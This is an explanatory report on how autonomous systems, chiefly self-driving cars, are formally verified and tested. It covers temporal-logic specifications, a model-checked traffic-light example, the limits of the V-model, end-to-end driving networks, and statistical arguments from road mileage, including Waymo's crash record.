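# Verifying autonomous systems: which properties to check and how to check them

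## What does it mean to verify an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that takes a goal from people and works out for itself how to reach it, in surroundings that its designers cannot fully predict. The self-driving car is a familiar example. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of an international workshop, describes others, including a drone that inspects underground mines and a robot arm meant to catch debris in orbit. Verifying such a system means checking that it has stated properties, for instance that a car never comes closer than a set distance to a pedestrian. Someone has to choose the properties and a way of checking them before anyone can trust the result.

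Researchers do not agree on a single definition of autonomy, but *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) finds some consensus around independent decisions, limited human intervention and an unpredictable environment. Intelligence is not one of these criteria, so a robot in an assembly plant may run intelligently without a human operator and still be classed by the paper as automated rather than autonomous. Its owners control its environment so strictly that they can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. Nobody can predict a car's behavior in city traffic that completely, and this unpredictability makes autonomous systems harder to verify.

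### Three inputs and an answer

A typical verification problem has three inputs, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) labels S, E and Φ (the Greek letter phi). S is a model of the system, E is a model of the environment, meaning whatever lies outside the system and can affect it, and Φ is the property to check. A verification program joins S and E in a closed loop, in which each supplies the other's inputs, and works out whether the combination satisfies Φ. The answer is yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample, which is a possible run of the system that violates the property. An engineer can replay the counterexample to see where the design went wrong.

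In these terms, choosing which properties to check means choosing Φ, and choosing how to check them means choosing the procedure that produces the yes-or-no answer. People also have to write S and E, and the answer holds only for the S and E given to the procedure.

### A traffic light, checked in full

*Introduction to Embedded Systems* (Lee and Seshia, 2017), a textbook on the computers inside machines such as cars and factory robots, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The system S is the controller of a traffic light at a pedestrian crossing, and it reacts once per second. It shows cars a red light for 60 seconds and then a green one. The light turns yellow only after a pedestrian presses the button. If it has been green for at least a minute by then, it changes at once. Otherwise the controller enters a state called "pending", and the light stays green for the rest of the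 minute. Yellow lasts five seconds, and then the light turns red again.

The environment E is a pedestrian who is crossing, absent or waiting. At the start, the light is red for cars and the pedestrian is crossing. When the light turns green for cars, the pedestrian is absent. In each second after that, a new pedestrian may or may not arrive. The model is nondeterministic, meaning that it leaves this choice open, so it covers every possible pattern of arrivals. Lee and Seshia point out that a model of pedestrian flow through a whole city could do the same job but would include far more detail than necessary.

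That leaves Φ. Ordinary English is a risky language for it. Lee and Seshia quote the standard for SpaceWire, a communication protocol that space agencies use, which requires a device to enter a certain state "after a system reset". The phrase leaves open whether the device must do so on the very next tick of the clock or at some later one. Temporal logic removes that kind of doubt. Amir Pnueli first used it to specify programs in 1977, and its most common form, linear temporal logic, makes statements about a run of the system, written as a sequence of steps q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→):

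- G φ, "always φ": φ holds from every step of the run onwards.
- F φ, "eventually φ": φ holds from at least one step onwards.
- X φ, "next φ": φ holds from the following step onwards.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ holds from some step onwards, and φ holds at every step before it.

A system satisfies a formula if all its possible runs do. Proving this therefore requires accounting for every run, though a single run that violates the formula is enough to disprove it.

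Two properties will do for the crossing. No pedestrian should be on the road while cars have green:

G ¬(green ∧ crossing)

And whoever waits should at some point get across:

G (waiting → F crossing)

The first formula is a safety property, which informally means that nothing bad happens. The second is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. More precisely, if a run violates a safety property, some finite opening stretch of it contains a violation that nothing later can repair. With a liveness property, every finite opening stretch can still continue in a way that satisfies the property. However long the pedestrian has waited, the light may change in the next second. A test of fixed length can therefore expose a violation of a safety property but never of a liveness property. Adding a deadline makes the pedestrian's requirement a safety property, because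 any violation of "across within two minutes" is clear by the end of the second minute.

To check the safety property, a model-checking program starts from the initial state, finds every state that can follow it, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. For the crossing, it finds 188 states. There are this many because each state includes the controller's count of elapsed seconds. The light is red with a pedestrian crossing in 61 states, green with no pedestrian present in 61, pending with a pedestrian waiting in 60, and yellow with a pedestrian waiting in 6. No state has a green light while a pedestrian is crossing, so the safety property holds.

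The same search can run out of memory on a larger model. A hundred yes-or-no variables, a small number in practice according to Lee and Seshia, allow 2¹⁰⁰ states. Engineers therefore hide whatever the property does not depend on. Hiding the counter here leaves four states:

| State | Light for cars | Pedestrian | Possible next states | Green while crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | crossing | 1, 2 | no |
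| 2 | green | absent | 2, 3, 4 | no |
| 3 | pending | waiting | 3, 4 | no |
| 4 | yellow | waiting | 4, 1 | no |

Every run of the 188-state model is also a run of this smaller one, so the safety property, which holds in all four rows, holds for the original too. The small model also allows extra runs, so a property that fails in it may still hold for the original. The liveness property fails in the small model because, without the counter, nothing forces the yellow light to end, and the model can stay in state 4 forever while the pedestrian waits.

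That counterexample is spurious because the real controller can't produce it. With the counter back in the model, a waiting pedestrian passes through at most 60 pending states and 6 yellow states, each lasting one second, and so crosses within 66 seconds. The liveness property therefore holds. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates this process. It starts with nearly every variable hidden, tests each counterexample against the original model, and restores variables until it finds a proof or a real counterexample.

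The yes answer depends heavily on E. In this model, the pedestrian always leaves the road by the time the cars get green. If E also includes a slow walker, the search soon finds that the same controller can reach a state where the cars have green while the pedestrian is still crossing. In the counterexample, the cars' light stays red for a minute with somebody on the road, then turns green with that person still there.

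### Whether the formula is the right one

Verification checks only whether the system satisfies Φ. Checking whether Φ is what people needed is called validation. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's way of telling the two apart. His question for verification is "Am I building the product right?" and his question for validation is "Am I building the right product?"

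Even the crossing's specification needs validation. "Green" in the safety formula refers to one state of the controller, but the lamp is also green in the pending state, which the formula does not mention. This is harmless here because pedestrians only wait in that state, but a different controller could let them cross while the lamp is green and still satisfy the formula. A more serious problem is that a light stuck on red satisfies both formulas, because cars never get green and no pedestrian ever has to wait. To rule this out, the specification needs another property such as G F green, which requires that a green phase always lies ahead.

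Experts also make mistakes when they specify what a system should do. Lee and Seshia's textbook contains a formula meant to express that a traffic light always cycles through green, yellow and red. The formula uses the "until" operator, so it requires yellow to follow each green eventually. But if no pedestrian ever comes, the controller correctly keeps the light green forever, which violates the formula. *Errata for Lee and Seshia* corrects the error, which a reader noticed.

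### From the crossing to the car

For a self-driving car, S is the driving system, meaning the hardware and software that drive the car. Engineers commonly divide its work among four parts. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a description of what is around the car, including each object's position and speed. Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts these into commands to the steering, brakes and motor.

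Checking a single rule can involve all of these parts. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule that a car which sees a pedestrian must stop at least ten feet away. To check it, an engineer has to reason about how the system detects a pedestrian in its sensor signals, decides what to do, and carries out that decision. Each stage deals with different things (pixels, manoeuvres, brake pressure), so the requirements for each look different too. Leahy and colleagues think verification within one stage may be feasible, but that carrying a result from one stage to the next is the hard part.

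Some developers replace most of this chain with one neural network, trained end to end to produce a path or steering commands directly from sensor data. The boundaries then largely disappear, and with them the places where an engineer could have stated a property of perception alone or of planning alone. Properties of the car as a whole survive the change. Seshia and colleagues recommend that engineers specify the behaviour of the complete system anyway and do without an exact specification for each learned part. Their example is a car that keeps a minimum distance d from every object while it moves:

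G (moving → distance ≥ d)

The formula doesn't depend on the car's internal design. It has the same flaw as the formulas for the crossing, since a car that never leaves its parking space satisfies it. A usable specification would add at least F arrived.

The car differs most from the traffic light in its environment. Three pedestrian states were enough for the crossing, but no one can list everything that may happen on a road, so developers begin by limiting the conditions in which the car has to work. The set of conditions a driving system is designed for is called its operational design domain. It can cover places, times of day, weather, and features that the road or the traffic must or must not have. Farrell and colleagues observe that most autonomous systems now in use work only inside such limits. They regard this as sound engineering in many cases, since the limits make it feasible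 to deploy a system safely and to certify it.

Leahy and colleagues give a sample requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving, in daylight, on major highways. The accident rate is the property, and daylight and major highways are the domain. Meeting this requirement does not show that a car is safe at night or in a village. From the domain, we know there will be other cars on a dry motorway at noon, but the environment model E must also describe what their drivers may do.

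### Ways of getting the answer

Engineers check autonomous systems in a few main ways. Proof establishes Φ for a model, either by searching through all the model's states, as at the crossing, or by theorem proving, in which a computer checks a chain of logical steps from axioms to the property. Simulation runs the driving software through many artificial scenarios in search of a violation. This is valuable where a real-world failure could hurt someone, but a search that finds no violation does not prove that Φ holds. Road testing uses the real car and surroundings, so it needs no model of either, but Luckcuck warns that physical tests are often slow to set up and can endanger the testers early in development. In runtime monitoring, a program watches for violations while the car is in use, and its results apply only to the current journey.

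## Why are conventional methods not enough for a self-driving car?

Carmakers have long built software that people's lives depend on, for brakes, airbags and cruise control. They usually check it by following the V-model, a development plan that underlies ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. Engineers start at the top of the V's left arm by writing requirements for the whole vehicle. They divide these among the vehicle's systems, and keep dividing until each part is small enough to program. They then work up the right arm, testing the parts, the assembled systems and finally the vehicle. Each kind of test checks the product against the document at the same level on the left arm.

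A vehicle-level requirement might be that pressing the brake pedal cancels cruise control. One level down, the pedal's signal might have to reach the engine computer within 50 milliseconds. At the lowest level, one routine has to set the requested throttle to zero when the signal arrives. A programmer tests the routine alone, an engineer measures the delay in the assembled electronics, and a test driver presses the pedal on a track. When a test fails, the engineers know which document to go back to.

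The method also depends on the driver. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved, especially the driver, could control it. If cruise control fails to cancel, most drivers can still brake hard enough to stop, so the hazard gets a lower rating than it would if nobody could intervene. The standard then requires less rigorous development.

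Sifakis and Harel (2022) point out in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* that the V-model also assumes engineers know the requirements from the start, can divide them into properties of components, and can show that the whole system is correct by working up from the parts. They doubt that this is realistic even for complex systems without autonomy, which companies often build by modifying older ones.

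Standards for critical systems also expect a maker to establish trust in the product at design time and not change it afterwards. According to *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018), aircraft makers stockpile enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production, while Tesla was already changing the software in its customers' cars every month. Sifakis thinks such rigorous design is practical only for small systems, of perhaps hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A self-driving car's software has hundreds of millions of lines, according to *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021).

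### Where the V breaks

*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) identifies five problems that make the V-model hard to apply to self-driving cars, each affecting a different step. There is no driver to take over, the requirements are complex, some algorithms are non-deterministic, others learn from examples, and the car has to keep operating after a fault.

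Removing the driver changes the hazard rating at the top of the left arm, because engineers can no longer count on someone at the wheel to control a hazard. Failures that used to be rated minor become serious. The driver's other duties, such as noticing a strange noise or a door that isn't shut, become requirements for the machine.

The next step is to write those requirements, but nobody knows how to make the list complete. Human drivers cope with flooded roads, police hand signals and loose dogs without written instructions. Sifakis and Harel cite a US Department of Transportation document that lists 37 types of failure for light vehicles, many of them hard to analyse because they result from human or animal actions. They also cite a list of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. Even a complete list would not specify how the hazards combine.

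System designers decide what happens after a fault. Cruise control can switch itself off and leave the driver in control, but a driverless car on a motorway has to keep steering and braking, at least until it reaches a safe place to stop. This property, called fail-operational behaviour, requires backup sensors, computers and power supplies. Testers then have to check faults in combination with traffic situations. Koopman and Wagner recommend fault injection, in which testers cause faults on purpose, as an efficient way to reach rare cases.

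At the bottom of the V, a programmer normally turns a design document into code. With machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and nobody writes down what the network should do with each input. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Koopman says of machine learning that "you don't know how to write the requirements". He imagines engineers who train a car to avoid pedestrians by having people in orange safety shirts stand around it. The network may learn to recognise either arms and legs or orange shirts, and tests with the same people in the same shirts won't reveal which. Researchers at Google had a similar problem with a network that could identify dumbbells only in pictures where an arm was attached.

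The right arm of the V depends on tests that clearly pass or fail, but a non-deterministic algorithm may pass a test in one run and fail it in the next. Some planners generate random candidate paths and choose the best. If such a planner fails a scenario in 1% of runs, it has a 90% chance of passing ten times in a row, and a tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Repeatable conditions are also hard to arrange, even in simulation. For *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained small neural networks to steer a car in the driving simulator CARLA. To make the laps repeatable, they had to fix the simulator's time step, match each steering command to the right step and turn off the background loading of textures.

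Standards bodies have since addressed some of these gaps. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera works but its software misses a pedestrian in low sun. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO/TS 5083 as extending ISO 26262's principles to cars in which the driver is no longer the fallback. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components. But Ghalan and colleagues observe that such standards still depend on someone being able to list what may go wrong, and that the end-to-end models that drive best are the least suited to such a list.

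### When S, E and Φ are hard to write down

The alternative to testing is proof, which requires people to write down the system S, the environment E and the property Φ. Seshia and colleagues set out five challenges for "verified AI", meaning AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness. The challenges are to model the environment, specify the property, model systems that learn, build computational tools that can handle such systems, and design systems to be correct from the outset.

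Engineers traditionally model the environment as allowing more behaviour than can really occur, so that if Φ holds in the model, it also holds in reality. The model of the pedestrian crossing still relied on one restriction, that people clear the road in time, and few restrictions are certain on an open road. Suppose a self-driving car is waiting at a red light while traffic crosses in front of it, and Φ forbids collisions. If E allows every movement that a car can physically make, it includes a driver behind who never brakes. The checking program would then report a collision for any driving system, because the waiting car has nowhere to go. Such an alarm doesn't help engineers tell a good design from a bad one. Seshia and colleagues expect so many such alarms that verification would become useless in practice.

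Ghalan and colleagues trained one network in clear weather, fog, night and low sun, and it kept the simulated car in its lane on every test lap of an arterial road. They then calculated how far a disturbance could shift its steering at 133 points along the lap, allowing the disturbance's strength to vary from point to point. The calculation could not certify the network for fog or for night. In the worst patterns of disturbance, the steering errors were all in the same direction and added up to about 1.2 times the amount that would take the car out of its lane. These patterns are real counterexamples in the model, but none of the simulator's weather settings produces them.

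Shrinking E removes false alarms but risks leaving out something that does happen. Seshia and colleagues suggest using the design of S to derive assumptions under which Φ is sure to hold, and having the car monitor them as it drives. For the car at the red light, one assumption could be that the vehicle behind is slowing fast enough to stop, which the car can measure. If the assumption fails, though, the warning may come too late to help. Models of human drivers learned from data avoid many absurd cases, but their accuracy depends on the data and on the features the designers chose to record.

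The specification Φ is fairly easy to write for a minimum distance from other objects, but much harder for a component that recognises people. A formal definition would have to specify which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, including one who is half hidden behind a van or dressed as a dinosaur. Farrell and colleagues give "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate" as an example of a property that is difficult even to define. Temporal logic also fits poorly with training, because a formula is either true or false of a run, while training reduces a numerical loss averaged over many examples. One fatal error in a million examples may barely change that average.

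As for S, the full model of the pedestrian crossing had 188 states. A single camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, can take 256¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than four million digits. The network that processes the image may have millions of adjustable parameters. Each time a developer retrains it, S changes and the old proof no longer applies.

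Existing tools cannot yet handle a complete self-driving system. Fremont and colleagues reported in 2021 that verification methods did not scale to systems with complex learned perception. It is also hard to make such a system correct by construction, as chip designers do with software that translates a circuit description into hardware step by step and checks each step. Seshia and colleagues point out that systems mixing learned and programmed parts lack a theory, like the one for digital circuits, of how to combine correct parts into a correct whole.

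### Counting the tests

Testing every case is not a practical alternative to modelling, because there are too many cases. Suppose a tester describes a traffic scene by 20 features, such as the time of day, the amount of rain, the curve of the road and the distance to the nearest pedestrian, and allows five values for each. There are then 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, possible scenes. A simulator that ran a thousand per second would take about 3,000 years to get through them. Each scene is also only a snapshot. If any scene can follow any other, there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ possible sequences of ten.

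Combinatorial testing is the standard reply. Its advocates argue that most software failures depend on only a few factors at a time, so a tester can cover every combination of two or three values and skip the rest. The saving is enormous. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 combinations to cover. A random scene has a 1 in 25 chance of containing any given one of them. There must therefore always be some scene that covers at least a twenty-fifth of the combinations still missing. If the tester picks such a scene every time, the number left after n scenes is at most

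4,750 × (24/25)ⁿ

and this falls below one at n = 208. For triples, the same argument starts from 142,500 combinations and needs at most 1,478 scenes. The simulator would finish in under two seconds.

The guarantee covers only combinations of three features. A failure that requires night, rain, dark clothing, a bicycle and a bend in the road depends on five, and the 1,478 scenes may not include that combination. The method also covers only features that somebody has listed. Sifakis and Harel mention a report of an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A tester who had not listed the moon's position as a feature would have had no reason to create that scene.

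Dividing a continuous quantity into five values also leaves gaps. Ghalan and colleagues trained a network for the arterial road only in clear weather, then calculated its steering error as a fraction of the largest sustained error that the lane allows. In full fog the fraction was 0.69, within the limit, but at 41% of full strength it was 1.01. For low sun it rose from 0.37 at full strength to 1.87 at 60%. Checks at only the two ends of the scale would have missed both peaks. However, the car left its lane on every lap at full strength, even though the calculated error there was within the limit. The intermediate images were blends of a clear image and a disturbed one, and Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the car in such conditions.

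Testers of ordinary software can at least measure how much of the source code their tests have exercised. Sifakis and Harel see no clear equivalent for autonomous systems, because nobody has a comprehensive list of requirements and scenarios to measure against. Without such a list, a tester can't tell whether a thousand scenes cover most of the problem or hardly any of it.

### Neither models nor learning alone

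Sifakis and Harel conclude that neither of the two main ways of building an autonomous system is enough by itself. In model-based design, engineers write explicit models and derive the system's behaviour from them. This gives strong guarantees for aircraft and factories, but engineers must foresee the situations and hazards the system will meet, and city traffic has too many. End-to-end learning handles more variety because nobody has to describe each situation in advance. But the resulting network's outputs come without an explanation, and Sifakis and Harel know of no rigorous technique for validating the network.

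They also doubt that traffic will be safe just because each car is. If four cars reach a four-way stop together and each strictly follows the right-of-way rule, all four may wait forever, even though each satisfies its own specification. Proving that such deadlocks can't happen is especially hard when the number of vehicles varies and how they interact depends on where they are. In general, no algorithm can decide such questions for systems with an arbitrary number of components, even if each component has finitely many states.

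Sifakis and Harel propose a hybrid in which learned components interpret the sensor data and model-based components choose the manoeuvres. Engineers can then prove, for example, that an overtaking procedure is correct, assuming the learned components work correctly. Sifakis and Harel call this relative verification and admit that someone still has to define what it means for a learned component to be correct, presumably in terms of probabilities. The proof rules out errors in the overtaking logic, but not a collision with a motorcycle that the perception system never detected.

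The argument applies most strongly to verifying a car that can drive anywhere. Developers can make the task smaller in two ways, both of which Koopman and Wagner recommended in 2016.

One option is to restrict the operational design domain and relax the limits in stages. In the example with 20 features, fixing ten of them leaves 5¹⁰ scenes, fewer than ten million, which the simulator could run in under three hours. Koopman gives the example of a car trained and operated only in downtown Pittsburgh. Sifakis and Harel agree that driving within a limited area makes perception much easier and reduces the number of possible interactions. But a developer who chooses the streets, hours and weather still cannot control what pedestrians do there.

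Each extension of the domain also needs new evidence. Ghalan and colleagues used the same method to train one network for a simulated highway and another for the arterial road, both only in clear weather. In fog, the highway network kept the car in its lane, but the arterial network did not. They investigated network size, image resolution and chance as explanations, and concluded that the roads themselves were the likely cause. Any guarantee holds only within the domain, so Fremont and colleagues want the car to detect when it is about to leave the domain and to have a safe fallback ready.

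The other way is to add a simpler checker that can block unsafe commands from the complex part. Engineers can then apply the ordinary V-model to the checker and leave the learned planner out of the safety argument. Koopman and Wagner thought in 2016 that this might allow engineers to use existing software safety methods for self-driving cars, even though certifying the autonomy algorithms themselves remained very difficult. Sifakis and Harel also favour runtime checks, but warn that the checker must detect danger early enough for a backup system to act. A checker that compares a planned speed with the speed limit can be very simple, but one that decides whether the road ahead is clear has to perceive the road, which brings back much of the original difficulty.

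Both replies weaken the claim that conventional methods have nothing to offer. But those methods work best where engineers can state the task's limits in advance, and they don't solve the problems of perceiving other road users and predicting their behaviour.

### What end-to-end models change

Driving models have changed since Sifakis and Harel wrote. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that "end-to-end" now covers much more than networks that turn camera images directly into steering. Many systems still produce recognisable intermediate results. For example, UniAD, an influential research model, detects and tracks objects, builds a map and predicts movements, but its developers train all these stages together to serve the final plan. Other systems use language models to reason about the scene, or learned "world models" to predict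 what would follow from each candidate path.

Joint training removes much of the middle of the V. Engineers can still inspect an intermediate map, but a correct map doesn't guarantee a safe path. Guan and colleagues note that when the car makes a mistake, it is hard to work out which part of the network caused it. Retraining to fix one error may change the behaviour everywhere else, so old test results provide little evidence about the retrained network. A language model's written explanation may not help, since it need not match what produced the path. Relative verification is also harder if a single network both interprets the scene and chooses the manoeuvre, because no separate decision-making part remains to verify.

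End-to-end models are easier to verify in one respect. A network that turns an image directly into a steering angle can be checked on the angle alone, without a formal definition of a lane marking, which is how Ghalan and colleagues avoided the specification problem. Their calculation covered the whole continuous range of strengths for the 133 points on the arterial road in a few minutes on one graphics processor, whereas testing just ten strengths per point would mean 10¹³³ combinations. But the method needs more computation as the network grows. Their largest network had about 100,000 artificial neurons, far fewer than modern driving models, and it only steered, at a constant 20 miles per hour.

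Industry has not settled on pure end-to-end driving. Sifakis and Harel named Waymo, the robotaxi company, as a developer of systems that rely solely on machine learning. Waymo (2026) now warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end designs and describes a separate onboard system that monitors every path its driving software proposes. The monitor resembles Koopman and Wagner's checker but is itself based on AI, so the conventional method does not simply apply to it.

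Testing also increasingly depends on learned models. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's driving software, the simulator that trains and tests it, and the "Critic" that evaluates its performance all use the same foundation model, a large network that serves as a common base. Improvements in the base can benefit all three, but defects can also affect all three. If the base represents some rare kind of vehicle badly, the driving software may mishandle it, the simulator may fail to produce it, and the Critic may not detect the problem. The V-model guards against this by comparing the product with requirements that people wrote separately.

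Guan and colleagues find that formal verification of end-to-end driving models lags far behind benchmark testing, and that most public evidence for the models' safety is still benchmark scores.

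## Can miles on the road show that a car is safe?

Robotaxi companies can offer records of driving on public roads as well as benchmark scores. A researcher can count the miles and crashes in these records and compare the crash rate with that of human drivers. This method doesn't require a model of the road or access to the neural network, but it does require a great many miles, because the worst crashes are rare. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven.

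### How many miles without a death?

Suppose a car has the same small probability λ of a fatal crash in each mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its probability of driving n miles without one is

(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ exp(−λn)

where exp(x) means e to the power x. A tester who wants to show that the rate is below λ needs a run so long that a car with a rate of λ would be unlikely to get through it. For a confidence level C, the chance of getting through should be only 1 − C:

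exp(−λn) = 1 − C, and so n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the number of miles the tester needs is 3 divided by the rate. For the human death rate, this gives 275 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

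The 95% means that a car no better than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. It is not the probability that the car is safe. Deaths during the test raise the required mileage, because the test must then continue until a car with the human death rate would have had only a 5% chance of so few deaths. That takes 435 million miles in total with one death, or 578 million with two.

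Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure a car's failure rate, or to show that it beats the human rate by a fifth. All their answers assume 95% confidence:

| What the tester wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
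| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figures in the last row come from the formula

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the car's. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A tester content with a 50% chance can drop the 0.842 and needs 5 billion miles for deaths instead of 11 billion. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, small improvements are very expensive to demonstrate. A car that is 5% better than human drivers would need 215 billion miles, while one with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion.

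Software engineers had met this obstacle by 1993, when Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, examined software that must fail less than once in a billion hours, a common target for flight controls. By the formula above, confirming that rate would require one computer to run without failure for about 340,000 years. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "ultra-high reliability" for requirements that no feasible amount of testing can confirm by itself. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that, if nothing else is known about a system, one that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

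In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye stated a similar limit for cars as a lemma. If a car has a small probability p of an accident in each hour, a test lasting 1/p hours has at least a 14% chance (e⁻²) of containing no accident, and close to a 37% chance when p is very small. So a test of that length can't reliably distinguish this car from one that never crashes.

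### Counting what is known beforehand

These calculations leave out everything the developer learned before the test, which Bayesian methods include. An assessor starts with a probability distribution over the car's possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it as the car drives more miles. With few or no deaths in the data, though, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify every detail of it.

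Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) develops a version for cars, in which the assessor states a probability θ that the rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. The assessor also gives a lower limit for any car's rate, since a tyre may burst however good the software is. Infinitely many priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence that the car meets the required rate p.

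With no deaths, the least favourable prior is easy to find. It puts the good cars exactly at the goal ε, as bad as the assessor's statement allows, and all the others just above p, where they are hardest to detect. Solving for the number of miles gives

n = ln[ C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ) ] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate, ε to a hundredth of it and C to 95%. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

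The prior belief reduces the number of miles required, so the evidence for it has to be good. At even odds, the formula gives 273 million miles, which is almost the same as the RAND figure. At 95%, it gives zero, because the assessor already has the required confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the evidence could come from simulation, from the record of similar systems, or from conventional verification of a simple safety subsystem that can bring the car to a stop. But 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a lot to have before any public testing.

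If there is one death and the other numbers are unchanged, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million in the ordinary calculation. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues allows for deaths, and after one the least favourable prior puts the good cars at the floor, which in their example is one death per 10¹⁵ miles. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so the death counts very heavily against the assessor's belief. The requirement now also depends on the floor, which had no effect while there were no deaths. With a floor of one death per 10¹² miles, the requirement is about 920 million miles.

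### What the robotaxi record shows

Kalra and Paddock wrote about fleets of a few dozen test cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company compares their crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death.

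The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that companies must send to the US road safety regulator. These include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report to the police, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They kept 159 of the 736 crashes involving several companies' cars between 2021 and 2024, including doubtful cases. Waymo's cars, driving without a human, had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. The researchers had classed 39 of the 64 as "maybe" and only 25 as clear cases, so including the doubtful ones raised Waymo's crash rate.

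The table gives both comparisons by city, in crashes per million miles:

| City | All reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (Teoh and colleagues): Waymo | Human drivers | Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo): Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
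| Atlanta | – | – | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Austin looks like an exception in the IIHS figures, but Waymo had only two crashes there in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo's later data, from 21 million miles in the city, show a large reduction in injury crashes. In San Francisco, the IIHS figures show a reduction of only 35%, about half the reduction in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

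There are enough miles to draw conclusions about injuries, but not about deaths. On injuries, two research groups using different methods reach the same conclusion about Waymo.

### Counting the deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports from July 2021 to the end of 2024. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. This was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, according to federal records cited by Bigad Shaban for NBC Bay Area. That September, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it was turning into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in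 hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

There may have been other fatal crashes, but probably not many. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death over all 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. So there could have been at most one more fatal crash, unless Waymo was still waiting for the police report on a recent case.

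The same method that gave 435 and 578 million miles also gives an upper limit on the death rate for a known distance. At 271.3 million miles and 95% confidence, the limits are:

| Deaths so far | Upper limit, deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

With no deaths, Waymo would have been within a few million miles of showing that it matched the human rate of 1.09. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week, so the remaining miles would have taken about a week. With two deaths, the fleet needs 578 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, it would reach that total about a year and a half after June 2026 if there were no more deaths.

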